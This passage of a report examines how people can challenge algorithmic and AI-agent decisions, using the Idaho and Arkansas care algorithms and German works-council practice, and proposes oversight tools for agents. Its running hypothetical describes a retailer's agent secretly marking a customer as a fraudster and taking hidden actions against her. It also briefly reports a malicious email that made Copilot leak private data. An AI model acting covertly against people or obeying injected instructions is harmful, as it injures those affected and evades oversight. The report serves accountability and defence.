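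Pi and colleagues report that the state restored lost benefits to individuals but resisted an audit or withdrawal of the algorithm. This was cheaper, because restoring one person's hours of care meant paying only for that person, while an audit might show that the state owed care to thousands. Evidence that the state had to disclose in the litigation still showed that the algorithm assigned too few hours and failed to account for certain conditions.

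### Systems that return under another name

Arkansas replaced the algorithm in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes the new system as less complex but still algorithmic. The old system had cut people's hours of care. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* says the new one found 30% of the people in the program ineligible for any. Many lost their care before they had a chance to appeal.

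Others still received care, but for fewer hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* describes a 71-year-old woman with leukemia whose weekly hours fell from 33 to 24 after the new assessment. The cut took effect even though she had appealed two weeks earlier.

In 2023 the state settled with three other people for $460,000, including their lawyers' fees. It also agreed to improve the program for all of its roughly 11,000 members, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). The state had stopped using the algorithm by then, but people had needed a new round of lawsuits to secure an appeal before a cut. The first round might have guaranteed that.

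*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and Moharana, 2024) uses 40 cases to study how organizations abandon algorithms because of actual or potential harm. It divides the process into six phases, any of which may recur: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The distinction between decision and death is useful because an organization can agree to give up a system but keep using it for years, as Idaho did. The paper also finds that the outcome depends on both the technology and the social system around it, so proving a technical fault may not be enough.

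Even banning a system may not end its use. San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that the police had evaded the ban by having others run searches for them. That March, voters allowed the police to adopt new surveillance tools and seek approval up to a year later.

It is not always bad for a suspended system to return. The South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee Luda in January 2021 because it had produced hate speech and used people's private data without consent. The company released a new version the following year, and if it had fixed those faults, a permanent ban would have achieved little. A ban should therefore describe what the system may not do. If a court forbids an agency to cut care without first allowing an appeal, the agency cannot avoid the order by buying different software, as it could if the court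 had banned only one named product.

### Making sure the remedy happens

A deadline needs a consequence that takes effect automatically. The Idaho settlement contained a goal and a right to ask for a deadline, so each delay led to another motion in court. It could have required that, if the new tool was not in use by a certain date, caseworkers would set the budgets until it was. The plaintiffs asked for something similar in 2024, but the judge refused in March 2025, partly because the change would have needed approval from the federal Medicaid agency and the state legislature. The two sides should agree on such a fallback and get it approved at the start.

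Any interim protection should cover everyone in the same position, including people who have not sued. If switching the system off would stop payments, a court or regulator can ban payment reductions instead. This will cost money if some of the reductions were correct, so the review should be finished quickly.

A named person should have the power to stop the system, with a deputy for weekends and holidays. That person also needs the technical means to stop it and a contract that allows it. In Idaho, the department attributed its delay to the federal government, the publisher and the plaintiffs. If one official had been responsible for the June 2022 deadline, that official would have had a strong reason to ask the court for more time before it passed.

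The organization should also publish what went wrong, when it started, how many people it affected and how they can have their cases reopened. Otherwise, people who never suspected the software won't know to ask. The organization should keep them informed of its progress while it carries out the remedy. Idaho's department must report its progress to people with disabilities and their families, and ask for their comments at least every six months until the court approves its plan for testing the new system.

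Someone outside the organization should check whether the remedy worked. Pi and colleagues recommend treating this as a separate stage of a challenge, because organizations often delay or narrow the changes they promised. The 2023 Arkansas settlement requires the state to send Legal Aid a quarterly report on appeals over lost benefits, according to The Arkadelphian's *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials* (2023). If the state had reported everyone who lost care, starting in the first quarter of 2019, the lawyers would quickly have seen how many people the new system was excluding. Counting only appeals would have missed people who lost care and never challenged the decision.

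## Applying these mechanisms to AI agents inside organizations

The people who sued in Idaho and Arkansas could point to a decision, because each had received a smaller budget or fewer hours of care. An AI agent may never produce such a definite decision. Suppose the shop's agent in the earlier example, which refused a customer a refund and flagged her account for fraud without telling her, works for a furniture retailer. The same afternoon, it delays her next delivery by a week and assigns a warehouse worker to inspect the sofa she returned, and he notices only that his list of jobs has grown.

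### What agents do at work in late 2026

Large organizations use agents most. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organizations stayed at 22%. *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 79% with agents in production, but only 20% of all respondents reported broad and consistent use. Genpact also sells services of this kind, so the McKinsey figures are probably a better guide.

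Agents are most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, where they seldom deal with the public. Other uses affect people more directly. *Agenten im Einsatz* (2026), by the law firm KLIEMT.Arbeitsrecht, mentions agents that book appointments, analyze job applications and control business processes. The German research organization Fraunhofer describes uses in sales, technical customer service and emergency care. Agents have spread quickly in Swiss workplaces, and many employees there feel that their managers don't understand the consequences, according to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten verbreiten sich im Schweizer Arbeitsalltag* (2026).

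Nobody knows how often these agents harm people. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving agents since 2022. An agent built on generative AI took the action in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) led to actual harm. The researchers warn that this share reflects which events they collected. Many records are demonstrations by security researchers, which rarely hurt anyone.

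### What changes for the people affected

An agent can do a lot of damage in steps that are each too small to challenge. The right to contest an automated decision under the GDPR requires a legal or similarly significant effect, and refusing a €40 refund probably doesn't have one. The fraud mark may not either, until it leads the retailer to close the account. Under the *SCHUFA* ruling, the customer can argue that the mark was the real decision if the retailer almost always closes accounts that carry it. She should therefore ask about the whole sequence of actions, including those that produced no message.

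Because an AI agent acts quickly, it can take more actions based on a mistake before anyone reviews the mistake. If an organization has two weeks to reply to a complaint, its agent could use a mistaken fraud mark against a customer to refuse her an installment plan, a delivery slot and a second refund before anyone looked at her complaint. The organization would then have to find and reverse those three refusals as well as correct the mark.

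She may also struggle to find out who caused the error. The retailer might rent a language model from one company, the software that turns it into an agent from another and its order database from a third. Each can change its part without telling the others. But 32% of the organizations in the McKinsey survey had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. A retailer that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer, so the customer deals with only one company, but she may have no supplier's documentation to request.

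Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, ask whom a person can face when an institution replaces its human representatives with an artificial agent. A customer can at least write to the retailer, but a warehouse worker has no dispute with the agent and may not know that it assigns his jobs. If it gives him twice as many inspections, he will probably complain to a supervisor, who may not know the reason either.

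### The existing routes compared

The table judges each route on the same five points as a way of challenging an agent.

| Route | What it can challenge | Delay | Cost per challenge | Information needed | Power to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | One action, and perhaps the steps behind it | Often two weeks to a month | Little for the person, staff time for the organization | The action and the reasons for it | None |
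| French consultation | Introducing the agent, or an important change | One or two months, plus any court case | Staff time, an expert, perhaps a lawyer | Plans, user numbers, effects on work | Suspension until the consultation ends |
| German consent | An agent that can monitor employees | Weeks to several months | Negotiation and an expert, at the employer's expense | What the agent records and who can see it | Strong, until an agreement or binding ruling |
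| Australian safety representative | Dangerous work | Minutes in an emergency | Little | Signs of a serious and immediate risk | Workers stop, but the agent may continue |
| Impact assessment | The assumptions behind its use | Usually no deadline | Little to object, more to prove | The assessment and evidence against it | None for outsiders |
| Complaint to a regulator | A breach of the law | Often months or years | Little or nothing | Signs of a breach | Strong, if the regulator acts |
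| Lawsuit | A breach of the law | Years, or weeks for an urgent order | High | Evidence that will convince a judge | Strong, if the claim succeeds |
| Pattern of reports | A fault that affects many people | Depends on the number of reports | Minutes to file | Group sizes and software versions | Only if a rule provides for it |

AI agents weaken individual appeals because they reduce the amount at stake in each case without reducing the cost of a review. If a reviewer costs a retailer €40 an hour and needs 45 minutes for a case, reviewing a dispute over a €40 refund costs €30. In Colorado, a company might argue that such a review was not "commercially reasonable". It might also save money by paying everyone who complains without investigating what went wrong.

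Works councils can stop an agent, but usually only when it is launched or clearly changed. An agent can gain its powers gradually. If the retailer lets it read the shift plan in March, suggest changes in May and make them in July, each step may look minor. A council should therefore ask for a list of what the agent may do and compare it with the list from the original consultation.

An impact assessment could be more useful for agents than for other systems. If the retailer's assessment lists every kind of action its agent may take, a single action outside the list proves that the assessment is out of date. The customer could show this with a record of that action and wouldn't need statistics.

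Regulators and courts may spend months studying an AI agent that changes in the meantime. If a retailer updates its agent monthly and an authority takes eight months to evaluate it, the authority's conclusion will be about a version the retailer replaced months earlier, and the retailer can claim to have fixed the problem. The authority should also examine how the retailer tests updates, since that is likely to change less often than the software.

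Pattern reporting is the only route that gets faster as the agent does more. But it needs the most preparation, because someone must already be collecting reports when the errors begin.

### How German works councils deal with agents

German practice mostly treats agents like any other AI system. vbw's *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), a model agreement from Bavarian employers, uses the AI Act's broad definition of an AI system, so it covers agents without a special clause. Lawyers still disagree about the details. When KLIEMT.Arbeitsrecht announced a discussion of agents in May 2026, its list of open questions included when an agent starts to monitor employees and when it counts as high-risk.

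An agent that works with employees will nearly always count as a monitoring device and need the works council's consent, because its records show who gave it each task and how fast colleagues responded. An agent that matches invoices overnight might record nothing about anyone. The council could then lose its right of consent, its strongest right, even though the agent does most of the accounting department's work, and would have to rely on its weaker rights over changes in operations.

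Gehrmann and colleagues suggest sorting AI systems into three classes. The employer may introduce a green system after informing the council, a yellow one needs approval from an AI committee, and a red one needs approval from the company's central works council. This saves time on harmless tools, but the right class for an agent can change in an afternoon. An agent that drafts replies to customers may be green, but it should probably be red once someone connects it to the shift plan. The class should therefore depend on what the agent can do, and the employer should have to reclassify it before giving it access to another program.

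Gehrmann and colleagues explain that employers also prefer to negotiate over one central software platform instead of each application on it. That is reasonable for a word processor and a calendar, but a council that has approved a platform may find that employees have built dozens of agents on it, including some that assign work to colleagues. The council could approve the platform but require separate consent for any agent that assigns work, evaluates people or changes their pay.

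When negotiations get stuck, the guide suggests a temporary agreement under which the council tolerates an AI tool in exchange for monitoring and audit rights. This suits agents quite well, since neither side can predict everything an agent will do, but the agreement should expire on a fixed date. Kuttner (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!*, argues that the Works Constitution Act is only backward-looking, and calls for a mandatory sequence of demonstration, proof of concept, pilot and roll-out. The council would then have several chances to object before launch, but it would still need a rule for capabilities the agent gains afterwards.

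Repeated reviews also cost money. Gehrmann and colleagues mention €833 a day as a starting point for negotiating an expert's fee. If an expert spent three days on each monthly update, the employer would pay almost €30,000 a year for one agent. A council might get more from the same money by having the expert examine only updates that give the agent new powers.

### Finding out which agent acted

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea by proposing an ID for each "instance" of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own user, history and tools, because two copies of the same software can behave differently. If an agent divides a job among sub-agents, the ID could link their actions to the original agent.

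A second measure, identity binding, would tie the agent to a person or company that can answer for it, as a license plate ties a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it when somebody has a legitimate claim.

According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the July 2026 attack on it, but the traffic contained no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible. The two companies made the connection only when their investigations came together. The furniture customer has an easier task because she knows which retailer she bought from. But if a supplier's agent cancelled her order by contacting the retailer's agent, even the retailer might not know at first whose mistake it was.

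For most affected people, a reference number would be enough. The retailer could put one on every message its agent sends and every job it assigns, and a reviewer could use it to find the record of that action. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Letting only the retailer look up the number reduces the risk of targeting. When the customer quotes the number, the retailer should also have to tell her about every related action, including hidden ones such as the fraud mark.

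### Keeping the records long enough

A reference number is useless if the record behind it has gone. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator needs in order to find the cause of an agent's error. They distinguish three kinds of cause, and the refused refund could have any of them:

- A system factor lies in how somebody built or trained the agent. A recent update may have changed how it interprets the refund policy.
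- A contextual factor lies in the situation. The order database may have been unavailable, so the agent found no record of the return.
- A cognitive error is a failure to observe, understand, decide or act properly. The agent may have had the right return date and overlooked it. The authors use this term for observable behavior and do not assume that agents think like people.

To tell these apart, the investigator needs the instructions and data the agent received, its written reasoning, its actions, the exact software version and any errors in the programs it used. The developer should also keep a log of what changed in each version. The written reasoning helps, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

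Outsiders rarely get such records. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the fault, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public accounts still omit the information needed to tell why Copilot followed the email's instructions and whether the fix is adequate. An affected person would have the same difficulty if a company told her only that it had solved the problem.

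Records may also be deleted before a review begins. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of any storage. An organization normally has a month to answer a request for personal data, so a customer could receive her answer just after the supplier deleted the evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that the company can extend for an investigation, and longer storage where errors are more likely or more serious. The retailer should start preserving the relevant records on the day it receives a complaint, and its contracts should require its suppliers to do the same.

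The records that help a customer can also be used to watch employees. A German works council might want to negotiate how long the employer keeps them. But Gehrmann and colleagues report that in December 2024 a regional labor court in Hesse held that data protection is not part of the council's enforceable right over monitoring technology. Even if the employer breaks a ban on using the records in appraisals, a court may still accept them as evidence against an employee, unless the employer also broke data protection law. Giving the records to a reviewer outside the employee's chain of command would be safer.

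### Undoing what an agent has done

Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which would undo an agent's individual actions much as a bank voids a fraudulent payment. For an affected person, a rollback can matter more than stopping the agent. The retailer could remove the fraud mark and pay the refund in minutes while the agent continued with other customers.

Some actions are much harder to reverse. If the agent has told a credit agency that the customer didn't pay, the retailer can send a correction but cannot make a lender reconsider last week's refusal. Undoing an action can also hurt somebody else, as when giving the customer back her delivery slot would take it from another customer. The retailer should sort the agent's actions by how easily it can reverse them, and have a person approve the ones it cannot reverse.

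Easy rollbacks can also make organizations careless, because errors have milder consequences for them. Chan and colleagues call this moral hazard and suggest insurance premiums or deductibles as a remedy. A fixed payment to everyone whose case the retailer has to reverse would work similarly, and would also give people a reason to report small errors.

### An agent that takes 40,000 actions a month

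Suppose the furniture retailer's agent takes 40,000 actions a month that matter to a customer or employee. It gets 2% of them wrong, people notice 60% of the errors, and they report 10% of those they notice. A reviewer needs 45 minutes for each report. The table also shows what happens if the retailer expands and the agent takes ten times as many actions.

| | 40,000 actions a month | 400,000 actions a month |
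|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong actions | 800 | 8,000 |
| Noticed | 480 | 4,800 |
| Reported | 48 | 480 |
| Review time | 36 hours | 360 hours |
| Time to collect 98 reports | About two months | About six days |

The review takes about a quarter of one employee's time at the lower volume and more than two full-time employees at the higher one, or 3.2 seconds per action in both cases. If the agent saves the retailer even one minute of work per action, the reviews use up about 5% of the saving. The retailer can therefore sustain them, as long as it hires more reviewers when it expands the agent.

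As with other appeals, most errors would remain. At the lower volume, nobody would report 752 of the 800 monthly errors.

The 98 reports come from the earlier lending example, in which older people made up 10% of applicants and 40% of those who reported. If the agent's errors fall on older customers to the same degree, the statistical test should detect this after about 98 reports. A weaker pattern would take more reports to detect. On the mortgage data, Dai and colleagues needed 638 reports in one of their easier settings. The retailer would take more than a year to collect that many at the lower volume and 40 days at the higher one.

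The agent makes the same number of errors before the alarm whether the alarm comes after six days or two months. It takes about 82,000 actions to produce 98 reports, and about 1,600 of those actions are wrong. After the alarm, each week that the retailer spends deciding what to do adds about 190 errors at the lower volume and 1,900 at the higher one. An organization that expands its agent tenfold therefore needs to respond to alarms much faster than before.

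### When one faulty update produces many reports

The test assumes that reports are independent, meaning that one report from an older customer doesn't make the next report more likely to come from an older customer. Agents can easily break this assumption. Suppose an update prevents the agent from finding telephone orders, which come mostly from older customers. The agent refuses their refunds all morning, and 11 of them complain. The test counts these 11 reports as separate pieces of evidence, even though they all describe the same mistake.

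The effect on false alarms is dramatic. The test allows older customers to file up to 20% of reports in the long run. In the lending example, 22 reports in a row from older people set off the alarm. If the reports are independent and older customers file exactly 20% of them, the chance that the first 22 all come from older customers is less than one in a trillion. Now suppose that reports arrive in batches of 11, each caused by one fault, and that one fault in five happens to hit older customers. Their long-run share is still 20%, but the first two batches will both come from them with a probability of:

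0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or 1 in 25

The test was supposed to raise a false alarm for any one group at most once in 400 times, but these two batches alone make a false alarm 16 times as likely. The alarm would still have some use because the updates did harm older customers, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the agent consistently treats them worse.

A faulty update can also hide a real bias. If the update affects everyone, the many reports from younger customers will lower the score for older customers, and the test may miss a bias it was about to detect.

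Dai and colleagues note that their framework can also use statistical models without this assumption, but the administrator would need one that fits how an agent's faults spread. It would be simpler to use the action records to find reports with the same cause and count each fault once. The administrator could also restart the test with each update, but that would fail at the lower volume. With monthly updates, each version would attract about 48 reports before being replaced, too few to set off the alarm.

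The retailer should also watch for sudden jumps. At the lower volume, it averages between one and two reports a day. If reports were independent, it would receive 11 or more in a day about once in a million days. A daily count would therefore catch the telephone fault by the evening, while the slower test looked for lasting differences between groups.

### A combined scheme

No single route covers both the refused refund and the warehouse worker's extra inspections. A combined scheme could let different people start different kinds of review, with a stronger response where the evidence or the danger is greater. The numbers below are suggestions that an organization would have to adjust to its agent.

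1. **Anyone the agent affects can have an action reviewed.** This includes colleagues who never use it and people acting on someone's behalf. The organization freezes the records that day and replies within two weeks. If it can cheaply restore the earlier situation, it does so during the review.
2. **A confirmed error leads to a search.** The organization looks for other people affected by the same fault and reopens their cases within 30 days, whether or not they have complained.
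3. **A jump in reports or a statistical alarm leads to an investigation.** An independent administrator runs the count and the test. The organization must start investigating within two working days and publish its findings within ten.
4. **Representatives can suspend one function.** They may do this for up to ten working days after reviewers have confirmed three errors with the same cause. The works council can act for employees and a named consumer association for customers. A neutral chair can end the suspension early or extend it.
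5. **One credible report of serious danger is enough for an immediate stop.** Anybody can make it, even anonymously. A named manager must suspend the function the same day if it threatens someone's life, health or livelihood.
6. **New powers require a new decision.** The organization tells the representatives before it lets the agent take a new kind of action, and gets the works council's consent where the law requires it. It releases updates to a tenth of users first, so that the administrator can compare the versions.

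When the organization replies to a complaint, it should also justify what the agent did, which Dignum and colleagues distinguish from explaining it. If a retailer's agent refuses a refund, "The agent found no record of your return" explains the refusal, but the retailer must also show that its terms allow it to refuse on that ground.

With this scheme, the retailer would notice the telephone fault on the first evening, when it received the 11th report. An investigator could find the cause in the records and search for other telephone orders. If people noticed and reported these errors at the usual rates, the search would find about 180 customers who were wrongly refused refunds, and nearly all of them would get their money without complaining.

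A German employer and works council could put the parts that concern employees into a works agreement. The retailer could promise the customers' part in its terms of sale. Without a law, though, the retailer would probably leave out the association's power to suspend a function.

### Too many reports

Better notices could bring in more reports than the reviewers can handle. If people reported half the errors they noticed instead of a tenth, the retailer would need 180 hours of review a month at the lower volume and 1,800 hours, or about 12 full-time employees, at the higher one.

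Grouping reports by cause would greatly reduce the review time. Suppose 400 of the 480 monthly reports at the higher volume come from 20 faults, and the other 80 have nothing in common. A reviewer could fully examine three reports about each fault and all 80 of the others in 105 hours. If the samples confirm the faults, the remaining 340 people need only a five-minute check before the retailer corrects their cases. The total is 133 hours instead of 360. The retailer should use this shortcut only to decide in people's favor, and should still fully review any case it intends to refuse, because the software may have put that case in the wrong group.

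Customers may soon have their own agents write complaints for them. Chan and colleagues expect agents to become useful witnesses of incidents, but warn that they could flood reporting systems with convincing false reports. Accepting only one report per reference number limits the damage, because there can't be more reports than actions taken by the organization's agent.

### Retaliation

Someone who reports an agent at work may anger the manager who introduced it. If the warehouse worker complains about his extra inspections, the manager could search the agent's records for jobs he finished late. The scheme should therefore let him report through the works council, which would tell management about the fault without naming him. But somebody has to know who he is if he wants the retailer to change his own job list, and in a team of three his colleagues will guess anyway. He therefore also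 needs a rule that forbids punishing him for the report and requires the employer to prove that any later warning had another cause.

Customers can suffer retaliation that nobody intended. If the retailer stores complaints in a customer's file, the agent may read them when it assesses her next refund request and treat frequent complaints as a sign of fraud. The retailer should keep complaints in a separate system that the agent cannot read. The administrator could also compare how the agent treats people before and after they complain.

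### Needless stops

Representatives could suspend a harmless function by mistake or to gain an advantage in another dispute. Requiring three confirmed errors makes this harder, because a reviewer must first have found a real fault. But almost any agent that takes 400,000 actions a month will make the same mistake three times, so the rule should require more errors or a minimum error rate, unless the harm is serious. The neutral chair should also be able to decide within a day or two, since a ten-day stop may cost the retailer more than the fault.

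The cost of a stop depends on what replaces the function. Suppose 5% of the agent's actions are refund refusals and an employee needs ten minutes to decide each case. At the lower volume, the retailer would need 333 hours of work a month, or about two employees. At the higher volume it would need 22 employees, whom it could hardly find and train in a day. It could instead pay all refunds below €50 automatically and hold larger claims for its staff. Some customers would get money they weren't owed, but the retailer could calculate that cost in advance and compare it with the cost of keeping more people who know how to handle refunds.
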